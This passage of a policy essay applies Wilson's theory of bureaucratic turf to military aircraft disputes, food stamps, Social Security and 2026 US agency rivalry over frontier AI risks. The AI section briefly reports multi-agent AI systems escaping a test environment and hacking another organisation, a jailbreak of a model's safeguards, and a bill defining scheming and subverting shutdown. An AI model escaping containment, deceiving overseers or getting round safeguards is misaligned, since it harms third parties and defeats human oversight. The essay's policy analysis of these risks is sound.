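Wilson's theory predicts the Navy's half-heartedness, but the weight problem was real, and naval officers with no interest in turf would have objected to it. The growth hypothesis also fits, since the Navy ended up with a whole programme instead of a share in one. A comparison with the F-4 Phantom helps a little. The Air Force, also under pressure from McNamara, bought large numbers of that aircraft although the Navy had developed it, and the arrangement worked. Once the Air Force had its Phantoms, it could modify and use them without the Navy's approval, so officers seem to have minded sharing decisions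 more than sharing a design.

### Retiring the A-10

The A-10 is a slow, armoured jet that the Air Force built around a large cannon for close air support. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* says the Air Force developed it to pre-empt the Cheyenne, an attack helicopter that the Army was planning. The Cheyenne had small wings and a propeller at the back, so it would not have counted as a helicopter under the 1952 memorandum, which required all lift and thrust to come from rotors. The Army cancelled the Cheyenne in 1972. The Air Force went ahead with the A-10, but its leaders have spent much of the time since trying to get rid of it.

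The same article covers a plan to cut five A-10 squadrons and eventually replace the other 246 aircraft with the F-35, a fighter that can do several jobs. In 2014 the Air Force proposed retiring the whole fleet to save $4.2 billion over five years, but Congress refused. In 2015 the Air Force removed a general from his post after he told officers that praising the A-10 to Congress amounted to treason. That year a reporter asked the secretary of the Army, John McHugh, whether the Army would take over the A-10. He said there was no chance, and that close support by such aircraft was the Air Force's job. The Army had evidently come to value the 1966 division of aircraft as well, or else it didn't want to pay for the A-10.

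In 2025 the Air Force asked to retire all the remaining A-10s within a year. The aircraft then did unexpectedly well in the war with Iran, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa jak odgłos działka. Słynne amerykańskie samoloty jednak nie zostaną uziemione?* (2026). By June 2026 the Air Force was saying it would keep them through the 2030 fiscal year. McKee's *A-10 extension won't save Arizona's Warthog mission, Air Force says* (2026) found that most of the infrastructure supporting them would still disappear. The last operational A-10 left Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that September, ending the aircraft's five decades there, according to Stassis's *Nellis Air Force Base says goodbye to last A-10 Thunderbolt II* (2026).

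Two months earlier, in July, House members had introduced a bill to stop the retirements until a certified replacement is in operation (D'Urso, 2026, *'BRRRRT Act' Introduced in U.S. Congress*). The Air Force had not identified a replacement, according to *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying* (Scanlon, 2026). But support in Congress for keeping the aircraft is weakening. In December Joni Ernst, an outgoing senator who had fought earlier attempts to retire it, said it might be time to let it go (Newdick, 2026, *Once An A-10 Defender, Senator Now Says It May Be Time*).

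Air Force leaders have a reasonable military argument that a slow aircraft won't survive against modern air defences. They also expected to spend the savings on other aircraft, so they weren't offering to shrink. The retirement attempts are therefore weak evidence on whether the Air Force values autonomy over growth. The timing is more suggestive, because the Air Force bought a specialised aircraft for close support when the Army threatened to take over the task, and lost interest when that threat receded. Its leaders never proposed giving up the task itself.

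### The drone bid and the cargo plane

In 2007 the Air Force asked the Pentagon to make it executive agent for all medium- and high-altitude drones. An executive agent manages a class of equipment on behalf of every service, so the Air Force would have overseen the Army's and Navy's purchases of these drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2007) reports that the House Armed Services Committee gave the Pentagon about a year to explain its plans for an executive agent for drones that fly above 3,500 feet. That September Deputy Secretary of Defense Gordon England rejected the Air Force's request. He instead set up a task force under the Pentagon's purchasing office and told the Army and the Air Force to combine their buying of two similar drones, the Sky Warrior and the Predator.

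The Air Force's bid looked like expansion because it would have extended the service's authority over equipment that other services were paying for, at a time when spending on drones was rising fast. Its officers also had practical reasons for the bid, because uncoordinated drones can collide with other aircraft and interfere with one another's radio signals.

But a wish to exclude rivals fits just as well. The Sky Warrior weighed less than 5,000 pounds, so it would have met the 1952 weight limit. But it could carry missiles, and the Army planned to put it under ground commanders. In effect, the Army was about to acquire armed aeroplanes for close support, which the Air Force had been trying to prevent for more than fifty years. Wilson and the growth hypothesis both predict a fight over a core task, and by 2007 Air Force leaders plainly regarded anything that flew at those heights as theirs.

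The way the Air Force supplied drones is more informative than the bid. If its leaders had mainly wanted a bigger drone force, they should have welcomed the war commanders' demand for more flights over Iraq and Afghanistan. Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, complained in April 2008 that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been like pulling teeth. He blamed people who were stuck in old ways of doing business, and he assigned his own task force to the problem. The Air Force did greatly expand its drone flights, partly because he pushed. Crews and ground equipment were also short, so reluctance doesn't explain the whole delay.

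A dispute over small cargo planes, which began about the same time, is a better test because the Air Force won it. The Army wanted a new plane to supply its forward troops, something the 1966 agreement had reserved for the Air Force. *Cargo Chaos* (2006), an opinion article, accuses the Air Force of joining the programme to protect its turf and then delaying it, while a congressional subcommittee cut $109 million from the Army's budget. In 2009 Gates gave the whole programme to the Air Force and halved it to 38 aircraft. In early 2012 the Air Force announced it would retire the planes, including some still in the factory.

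Officials who wanted growth would have kept a programme they already controlled. Defence budgets were falling by then, and the Air Force argued, perhaps rightly, that its larger C-130 transports could do the work more cheaply. But it had known about the C-130 when it joined the programme. The Coast Guard and Special Operations Command took the unwanted planes, and the ordinary Army units that were supposed to fly them got none.

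## Food stamps and disability benefits, two large tasks that agencies did not want

The Air Force gave up 38 small cargo planes, but in the 1970s the Department of Agriculture tried to give up one of its most expensive programmes, food stamps, which help poor families buy food. Wilson cites the attempt in the opening pages of "Turf". Elsewhere in *Bureaucracy* he describes the trouble at the Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, after Congress also told it to judge who was disabled or poor. Officials who cared mainly about the size of their budgets should have welcomed both tasks.

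### How a farm department came to run a welfare programme

Food stamps began as a way to help farmers. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Public Assistance* (1980) traces federal food aid to the Potato Control Act of 1935, which let the secretary of agriculture buy surplus crops for distribution to poor families, mainly to support farm prices. The first stamp program ran from 1939 to 1943. Families bought orange stamps, which they could spend on any food, and received free blue stamps, which they could spend only on surplus foods.

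In the 1950s Leonor Sullivan, a Democratic congresswoman from St Louis, campaigned to bring food stamps back, mainly to help the poor. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, opposed her. In 1959 the Republicans on the House Agriculture Committee objected that her bill would put the Agriculture Department "directly into the welfare field", which they thought closer to the work of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). Congress authorised the programme anyway, and Benson never used the authority.

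His Democratic successor, Orville Freeman, started pilot projects in 1961, and his staff let families spend the stamps on any food a shop sold. The pilots helped the poor but did little to use up surpluses. Congress made the programme permanent in 1964, after urban members agreed to vote for a wheat and cotton bill if rural members voted for food stamps. The programme stayed in the Department of Agriculture, although by then it was only loosely connected to farming.

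In 1969 President Nixon, who had just promised to end hunger, ordered the department to put its food programmes in a new unit, the Food and Nutrition Service. Wilson's rule about distant tasks predicts that an agency will treat unwelcome work this way, but here the order came from outside the agency.

### Earl Butz and the wrong half of his department

Wilson connects the attempted giveaway with both HEW and the Food and Nutrition Service, so it must have happened between 1969 and the end of the 1970s, when Congress took education out of HEW and renamed it. The most likely candidate is a proposal by Earl Butz, agriculture secretary under Nixon and Ford. Butz said at a press conference on 20 October 1975 that he had "strongly recommended" moving the domestic food programmes to HEW. The transcript is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Food Stamps* file.

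Butz had brought a chart of his budget. He complained that Agriculture had become "a major welfare department", and that his budget staff had lumped together research, conservation, and animal and plant inspection, which it had done for years, under the label "Other". He also joked that the Interior Department was always trying to take over half of his department, "but the wrong half". (Interior had wanted the national forests back, on and off, ever since Pinchot took them.)

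Butz also had a practical reason. The White House set ceilings on the department's money and staff, but the law fixed who was entitled to food stamps, so he couldn't cut that spending to stay under a ceiling. He expected the cuts to fall instead on people such as his meat inspectors. Farmers, the department's oldest constituency, were also telling him that they couldn't find seasonal workers because men on benefits turned the jobs down. In his fifth rule, Wilson warns executives against tasks like this, in which serving one group annoys another.

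Butz offered the transfer only as part of a complete restructuring of welfare, and said his own people ran the programmes as well as anyone could. A memo in another file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library calls food stamps "primarily an income transfer program" and also leaves any fundamental change to a general reform. That reform never came. Ford lost the 1976 election, and Congress didn't pass Jimmy Carter's plan to replace food stamps and several other benefits with cash. The agriculture committees in Congress also stood to lose authority over the programmes. CWLA's *Administration Floating Plan to Re-Make HHS* raised the same obstacle when a later administration considered a transfer.

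The later attempt came in June 2018, when the White House proposed moving food stamps, by then called SNAP, to the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor. It argued that states had to report to two departments about much the same families. Congress didn't agree to the move. *Keep Food Programs at the USDA*, an opinion article by the law firm OFW Law, asks whether Agriculture would still deserve a seat in the Cabinet without so much of its budget. This turns the growth hypothesis into advice that a department should protect its size. The question is fair, but it doesn't seem to have worried Butz.

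### Two-thirds of the budget

davekasten's review of Wilson says that food stamps made up two-thirds of the department's budget. That is about right for all the domestic food programmes together, including school meals, but too high for food stamps alone. On Butz's chart the domestic programmes came to about $11 billion for 1976. Butz said that these and other spending he counted as welfare, such as $1.3 billion of food aid abroad, took more than three-quarters of his budget, so the domestic programmes must have taken roughly two-thirds. Food stamps cost about $6 billion, somewhere between a third and a half. In the late 1990s the two-thirds figure still covered all food and nutrition services, according to Government Executive's *Hunger Pangs* (1999).

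Reports still confuse the two shares. KUNC's *White House Plan Would Move Food Aid Out of USDA* (2018) put SNAP at around three-quarters of the department's spending, but also reported that SNAP paid out nearly $5 billion in a month. That is about $60 billion a year, less than half of the roughly $140 billion the department was spending. In the 2024 fiscal year, SNAP cost about $100 billion, roughly half of the department's spending.

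Even the lower share is a lot for a secretary to offer another department. But a large benefit budget needn't mean a large agency. Almost all of the money went to poor families, and state offices decided who qualified. Wilson had noticed something similar about pensions in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*. Social insurance paid out $54 billion in 1971, while Social Security had only 73,000 staff, many doing routine work.

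The case counts against Niskanen's simple model, in which officials maximise the total budget. It is much weaker evidence against the view that officials want money they can direct themselves. Butz may have been trying to protect that money by giving up the rest, and a secretary who wanted more autonomy would have done the same.

### Social Security and the right check

Social Security's staff had an unusually clear idea of their job. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security U.S.A* (1964) states that the most important goal is to pay benefits promptly and accurately, to the right person and at the right address. Handling a pension claim mostly means checking someone's age and earnings record, and the clerk and the applicant usually want the same result. According to davekasten, employees cheered when offices began to open on evenings and weekends, because it helped the people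 they served.

Congress added two programmes that didn't work this way. Disability Insurance, created in 1956, pays people who have contributed through payroll taxes and can no longer work. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which began in 1974, pays people who are poor and also old, blind or disabled. For SSI, staff have to check an applicant's income and savings, and many applications also require a judgement about disability.

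Summaries of Wilson differ over which programme caused the trouble. davekasten names Disability Insurance. Wilson mentions both Disability Insurance and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) on page 100 of *Bureaucracy*, and the book's index also lists that page under Social Security's means-tested programmes, which include SSI but not Disability Insurance. davekasten's summary seems to combine two episodes. The missed deadlines sound like the launch of SSI in January 1974, and the long conflict with Congress sounds like the disability reviews of the early 1980s.

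Before SSI, more than 1,300 state and local offices had paid similar benefits under their own rules. Social Security took over about three million of their clients at once. *Agency Under Stress*, a Brookings book by the political scientist Martha Derthick, describes what followed. Many payments were wrong, many eligible people received nothing, and the computer systems weren't ready. Field staff worked millions of hours of overtime, and the agency's other programmes suffered.

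It is hard to say how much of this came from a clash with the agency's mission. Unfinished computer systems would have spoiled the launch of a pension too, and millions of hours of overtime would lower morale in any office. Derthick puts much of the blame on presidents, Congress and the courts for giving the agency work without considering how it would be done. Still, some of the difficulty came from the work itself. A poor person's income can change from month to month, so the correct payment can change too. The benefit also depended on whether someone else was providing food and shelter, so clerks used to looking up earnings records now had to ask old people whether anyone else bought their groceries.

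The Disability Insurance reviews went worse. Congress ordered regular eligibility reviews in 1980, and the Reagan administration began them early, in 1981. Over the next three years, officials reviewed about 1.2 million cases and told nearly half a million people that their benefits would stop. More than 200,000 of them got their benefits back, mostly on appeal. Many states stopped carrying out the terminations, and in 1984 Congress rewrote the standard for ending benefits.

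Disability claims set staff against applicants in a way that pensions don't. Stapleton (2003), in *SSA's Organizational Culture and Its Compatibility with the Mission of Returning People*, drew on interviews inside and outside the agency and 11 years of research into its disability programmes. He writes that applicants have to show they can't work, often with help from a doctor or lawyer, while staff have to protect taxpayers' money. Many claims rest on back trouble or psychiatric illness, which are hard to verify. One interviewee said that beneficiaries saw the staff as "the Trust Fund police".

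In 1999 Congress gave the agency a still newer task, helping disabled people return to work, and Stapleton found that its habit of concentrating on eligibility got in the way. The agency paid outside organisations to do much of the new work, as Wilson's rule about distant tasks would predict, although Stapleton thought its leaders sincerely supported the change. By then the disability judgements that had disrupted the old pension agency were routine, so staff can evidently get used to a task that once seemed foreign to them, though here it took decades.

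### A clash with the mission, without a rival

Neither agency was fighting off a competitor. Butz was offering to give the food stamp program to HEW, which wasn't trying to seize it. With SSI, Social Security replaced hundreds of other offices and gained more control over the field than anyone had held before, but the launch still went badly. State agencies made most of the medical judgements on disability, but they worked for Social Security rather than competing with it.

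The two cases are therefore evidence for the internal part of Wilson's idea of autonomy, a shared sense of the job, but provide little evidence about the external part, freedom from rivals. The explosives dispute was nearly the reverse, since the FBI and ATF fought over work they both wanted. In the earlier table of predictions, food stamps and SSI belong with tasks that are outside an agency's core mission and that it would have largely to itself. For these tasks, Wilson's rules give no firm answer, while the growth hypothesis predicts that officials will want the work.

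However, Social Security didn't clearly refuse anything. Its leaders had argued for disability insurance since the 1940s, which fits either the growth hypothesis or a belief that disabled workers needed the money. SSI added only about 6 per cent to the benefits the agency paid ($5.9 billion in 1978, compared with $92.2 billion for the main Social Security programmes), and it put the agency through one of the worst periods in its history. Officials might have turned SSI down if they had known this beforehand, but nobody offered them the choice.

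### Appointees or staff

Perhaps Butz, and not his department, wanted to be rid of food stamps. The attitudes of agriculture secretaries followed party lines fairly closely. Benson, a Republican, refused to start the programme; Freeman, a Democrat, built it up; and Butz, another Republican, wanted to hand it over. In the 1958 House vote on Sullivan's bill, 82 per cent of the Democrats voting supported it and 85 per cent of the Republicans opposed it. On the day Butz talked about the transfer, he also presented a bill to remove about 3.4 million people from the programme and save $1.2 billion.

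The department's own analysts may have seen food stamps differently. In a statement published by the U.S. Senate (1975) that August, Senator George McGovern released parts of an Agriculture Department report that he said the White House budget office had suppressed. According to McGovern, the excerpts refuted alarming claims about the programme's growth. He was a leading Democratic critic of the administration, so his account isn't neutral, but it suggests that the hostility came from higher in the administration.

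Employees of the Food and Nutrition Service had even less reason to share Butz's view, since food aid was their core mission. They may have been unable to object. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, subtitled her chapter on the service's career staff under Reagan "Limited Opportunity, Limited Resistance". If they disagreed with Butz, "the department didn't want food stamps" means only that its head didn't want them, on behalf of the parts of the department that dealt with farming. This doesn't refute Wilson, whose claim is mainly about executives. But he also thought that executives protect their staff's idea of the job, and staff in a department with several agencies have several such ideas.

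At Social Security, too, career officials were keener than political appointees. Many of them wanted disability insurance in 1956, while Eisenhower's appointees opposed it. If anything, this strengthens the explanation based on appointees, because in both departments the clearest reluctance came from people a president had chosen.

Party doesn't fully explain Butz's position. If he had only wanted a smaller programme, he had some reason to keep it and tighten the rules himself, instead of giving it to a welfare department whose staff might defend it. A later Republican secretary, Ann Veneman, fought to keep a much smaller part of the department. Agri-Pulse's *History suggests moving USDA food programs unlikely* says that in 2002 she helped defeat a plan to move the whole animal and plant inspection service, part of what Butz's chart had called "Other", to the new Department of Homeland Security,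 although she did lose the service's border inspectors.

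## How the risks of frontier AI fall across four departments

Congress decided which department would run food stamps, but it has never assigned the risks of frontier AI to any one agency. Several agencies already do work that AI affects, so each has a claim to some of those risks. Wilson's argument suggests which ones they will compete for and which they will leave to others. This section begins with the work they were doing before the disputes of 2026.

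### Four agencies and their existing work

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. Its staff intercept communications, break into foreign networks, and protect the secret networks of the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. In 2023 the agency opened an AI Security Center to help AI companies and defence contractors keep foreign hackers out of their systems. The NSA's budget is secret, but the agency has tens of thousands of employees. Finding weaknesses in other people's software has been central to their work for decades.

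CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is tiny by comparison. Reports put its budget at $10 million to $15 million a year. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN article from August 2026, puts its staff at roughly 30, a third as many as its British counterpart has. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists develop measurements and technical standards and don't regulate anyone. CAISI's main job, unlike that of any of the larger agencies, is testing models, which it does under voluntary agreements with their developers. A separate part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, licenses exports of sensitive technology and can punish companies that ignore its rules.

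The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, look after the country's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the department. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest computers and thousands of scientists with security clearances. Universities and companies run nearly all the laboratories under contract, and their managers regularly take on paid projects for other departments. The laboratories are probably more willing to look for new work than a typical government office, so the growth hypothesis may fit them better than Wilson's.

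Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), established in 2018, can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in their networks, but it can mostly only advise the private companies that run power plants, hospitals and banks. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Republicans had accused it of censorship over its work against election misinformation, and the new administration ended that work. If Wilson's rule about learned vulnerabilities holds, CISA's leaders will now be wary of any task that involves judging what an AI model may say.

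### Six risks and their likely owners

Cyberattack is a core concern for both the NSA and CISA. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would be too dangerous. NSA staff would want such a model for attack as well as defence, and they might prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret to use it. CISA's staff would want the software's maker to fix the flaw at once, so the two agencies could disagree about how to handle flaws as well as about who runs the tests.

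The Treasury also has a claim, because banks are obvious targets. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that its secretary, Scott Bessent, led the administration's response to Mythos. An executive order of June 2026 then put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities, a job that looks very much like CISA's.

Expertise on biological and chemical weapons is scattered. To test whether a model could help someone make such a weapon, a tester has to know which answers are dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Army and Homeland Security each have a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland that studies dangerous germs. Energy's laboratories employ biologists and chemists. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is not one of the four departments, probably has more expertise on disease than any of them.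 But no department treats these weapons as central to its mission, and the people who know most about them work in specialised laboratories rather than in the jobs that lead to senior leadership.

Nuclear secrets are a much simpler case. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private company. A developer can't safely check what its model can output about bombs without help from people with the right clearances, many of whom work for Energy. The NNSA has already helped Anthropic build a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions. CAISI has some claim to organise the testing, and the networks that control nuclear weapons belong to Defense, but nobody else has much reason to want Energy's part.

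A thief can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. A competitor can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. FBI agents investigate the theft of trade secrets, NSA analysts watch foreign hackers, and Commerce officials decide which technologies may leave the country. Each agency considers its own part important, but none can protect a model without information from the others. The FBI's and ATF's experience with explosives suggests that these agencies will be slow to share that information.

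Federal policy has long divided critical infrastructure into sectors, each with a lead department, such as Energy for the power grid and Treasury for banks, and CISA coordinates among them. The agency executives Wilson describes like this kind of arrangement, with its clear boundaries. The arrangement would work less well if a bank, a hospital and a water plant all depended on the same AI model and the model failed in all three.

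No department is obviously responsible for the risk of losing human control over an AI system. According to Gold, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a system of several AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked into another organisation. If foreign hackers had done this, the FBI, the NSA and CISA would all have known their roles. It is much less clear whose job it is to find out beforehand that a model might do it by itself. CAISI's testers come closest to having that job, and Defense has a policy on weapons that can select targets without a human operator. But none of the four departments has a large staff whose careers depend on this problem.

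A sign of this neglect is what officials told AI companies in August about government reviews of new models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, they said the reviews would check whether a model could help make biological weapons, or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. These are all things a person might do with a model.

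The next table applies Wilson's rules to the six risks.

| Risk | Most relevant expertise | Others with a claim | Core mission for anyone? | What Wilson would expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | NSA, CISA | CAISI, Treasury, FBI | Yes, for several | A fight for control |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specialised laboratories in several departments | CAISI, Health and Human Services, FBI | Only for the laboratories | Reluctant sharing |
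| Nuclear secrets | Energy | Defense, CAISI | Yes, for Energy | Energy keeps it, with little argument |
| Theft of models | NSA, FBI | Commerce, Energy | In part, for several | Reluctant sharing, with quarrels over information |
| Infrastructure failures | CISA and each sector's lead department | NSA, CAISI | Yes, for CISA | Fixed boundaries |
| Loss of human control | CAISI | Energy, Defense | Only for part of CAISI | The large agencies leave it alone |

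It is hard to predict whether CAISI will take on loss of control, the risk in the last row. No other agency has claimed it, and CAISI's director could do so, as the young CIA did with covert operations. But CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, and the administration removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift in federal policy from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattack. A director who claimed loss of control would be taking up the part of CAISI's old mission that its political superiors liked least.

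Hardly any money has come with these tasks, so the growth hypothesis gives agencies little reason to want them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June executive order relies on existing appropriations. If the large agencies neglect loss of control, that will not be evidence for Wilson unless they have been offered funding for the work.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. He addressed it to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security but not the secretary of commerce. The omission may mean little, since Commerce isn't mainly a security department. But he also told the secretary of defense, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to write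 standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Commerce's CAISI does similar work but has no part in this.

Several agencies share most of the memorandum's larger tasks. The secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director were to form partnerships with companies to protect advanced models from theft, including distillation, with the NSA working through its AI Security Center. The same four officials were to set up exchanges of data and models. Three of them were also responsible for a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and had to coordinate with the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury. All this was due within 120 days, by early October. The Department of Energy alone leads the work on applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science.

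Wilson would expect trouble from the partnerships to prevent theft, because four officials have the same duty and each can build a separate relationship with the same few companies. The memorandum directs agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" these contacts, but only "when practicable", so an official who doesn't want to coordinate can say it wasn't practicable.

It defines controllability as the ability to monitor an AI system and take corrective action, and it makes research on controllability a priority for the agencies. It also demands that no company be able, without the government's approval, to disable or alter a system that soldiers depend on. An official can satisfy this demand with a contract clause, without learning whether the system will obey its users. If Wilson was right that measurable work drives out work that is hard to measure, the agencies will make faster progress with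 the contracts than with the research.

### A bill to put AI testing in Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different division of the work in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part, and to hand over code, training data and model weights if the department asked. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

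Unlike Memorandum 11, the bill makes loss of control a main part of Energy's work. Its definition covers a system that breaks its operators' rules, pursues goals they didn't intend, or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. Energy would have to test for this and for "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. Within 360 days, Energy would also send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which it would update every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

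On the bill's terms, neither Wilson's claim nor the growth hypothesis gives Energy's officials much reason to want this role, except perhaps in the weapons laboratories, which already do work close to classified testing of dangerous technology. The bill's list of harms also includes damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, which are far from the work of a Los Alamos physicist. Energy would also have to police companies that are now its partners in scientific research, and Wilson warned executives against tasks that create hostile constituencies. The Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary by a blog that follows security legislation, calls the proposal a de facto regulatory scheme and notes that it includes no new funding.

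Two senators made the proposal, so it is weak evidence of what the department wanted. An earlier bill of the same kind, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, listed in the ETO AGORA database, covered the NNSA and defined alignment, the field of research that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Legisletter, a bill tracker, lists no action on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in *S. 2938* since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, and therefore CAISI, while another committee oversees most of the Energy Department's work. Commerce Committee members would probably give up some of their influence over AI testing by approving the bill, much as the agriculture committees would have given up influence over food stamps.

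### The Pentagon and a supplier with conditions

Meanwhile, two departments used existing powers against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

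The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

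Amodei refused on 26 February. The following afternoon, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, and on 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

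Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the restrictions in March. On 27 August she ruled that the designation under a defence procurement law was unlawful and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She held that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not impose these penalties. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation under the other statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law was meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces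 its terms.

Anthropic then asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Hegseth's complaint was about autonomy in the ordinary sense, since he objected to an outsider limiting how his department did its work. But Wilson's executives worry about rival agencies and political overseers, not suppliers. The growth hypothesis explains even less, because the Pentagon gave up a useful tool and gained no money. Judge Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, fits the timing well. But the appeals court's majority accepted the department's security reasons, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, also said that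 relying so heavily on one supplier had been a mistake.

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that officials allowed the agency to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, to test the military's defences and to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Senior NSA officials had argued that flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder to find and patch without Mythos. Elsewhere in the department, the ban was applied inconsistently. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, and within a month it told them they didn't have to, at least for now.

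Wilson would have expected the NSA's position. The agency's staff wanted the best available tool for their core work, and they pressed for it although Hegseth, the head of their department, had called its maker a security risk. In the food stamp case, a secretary and an agency under him were also divided, but the agency's staff had little chance to object. The NSA's officials could point to a military loss that Hegseth would have had to answer for.

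### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse for hacking, on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said it had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent.

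The next day officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. The company had no good way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak.

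Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that it is unsettled whether export law applies when a foreigner uses a model that stays on American computers. He also argues that the government had no standard process for judging such a risk or choosing a proportionate remedy. Lutnick had a power that could remove a model from the market within hours, so officials used it.

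During those 18 days Anthropic's engineers worked on fixes in Washington, and CAISI and the NSA judged them together. At one point both agencies told the company that its changes weren't good enough, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The National Cyber Director, the Treasury and the White House science office joined the technical discussions. Wilson thought executives avoid this kind of joint venture, yet it produced a decision in under three weeks. But it concerned only two models from one company, it had the president's attention throughout, and neither CAISI nor the NSA had to accept the other as a permanent partner.

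### Departments or the White House

Officials gave different accounts of who ordered the shutdown. On the day itself, one told Axios that the Commerce Department had decided to act (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Three weeks later an official said that Lutnick had called Amodei "at the direction of President Trump". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort" and spoke of what "we" had wanted to do. On balance, the shutdown looks like a White House decision that Commerce carried out because it held the licensing power.

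The idea may have come from the NSA. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order with fears that China could copy the model. If the Post is right, an agency with a core interest in keeping Mythos from foreigners got what it wanted through another department's powers. It would also mean that the NSA's leaders were trying to restrict other people's access to the model even though they defended their own use of it.

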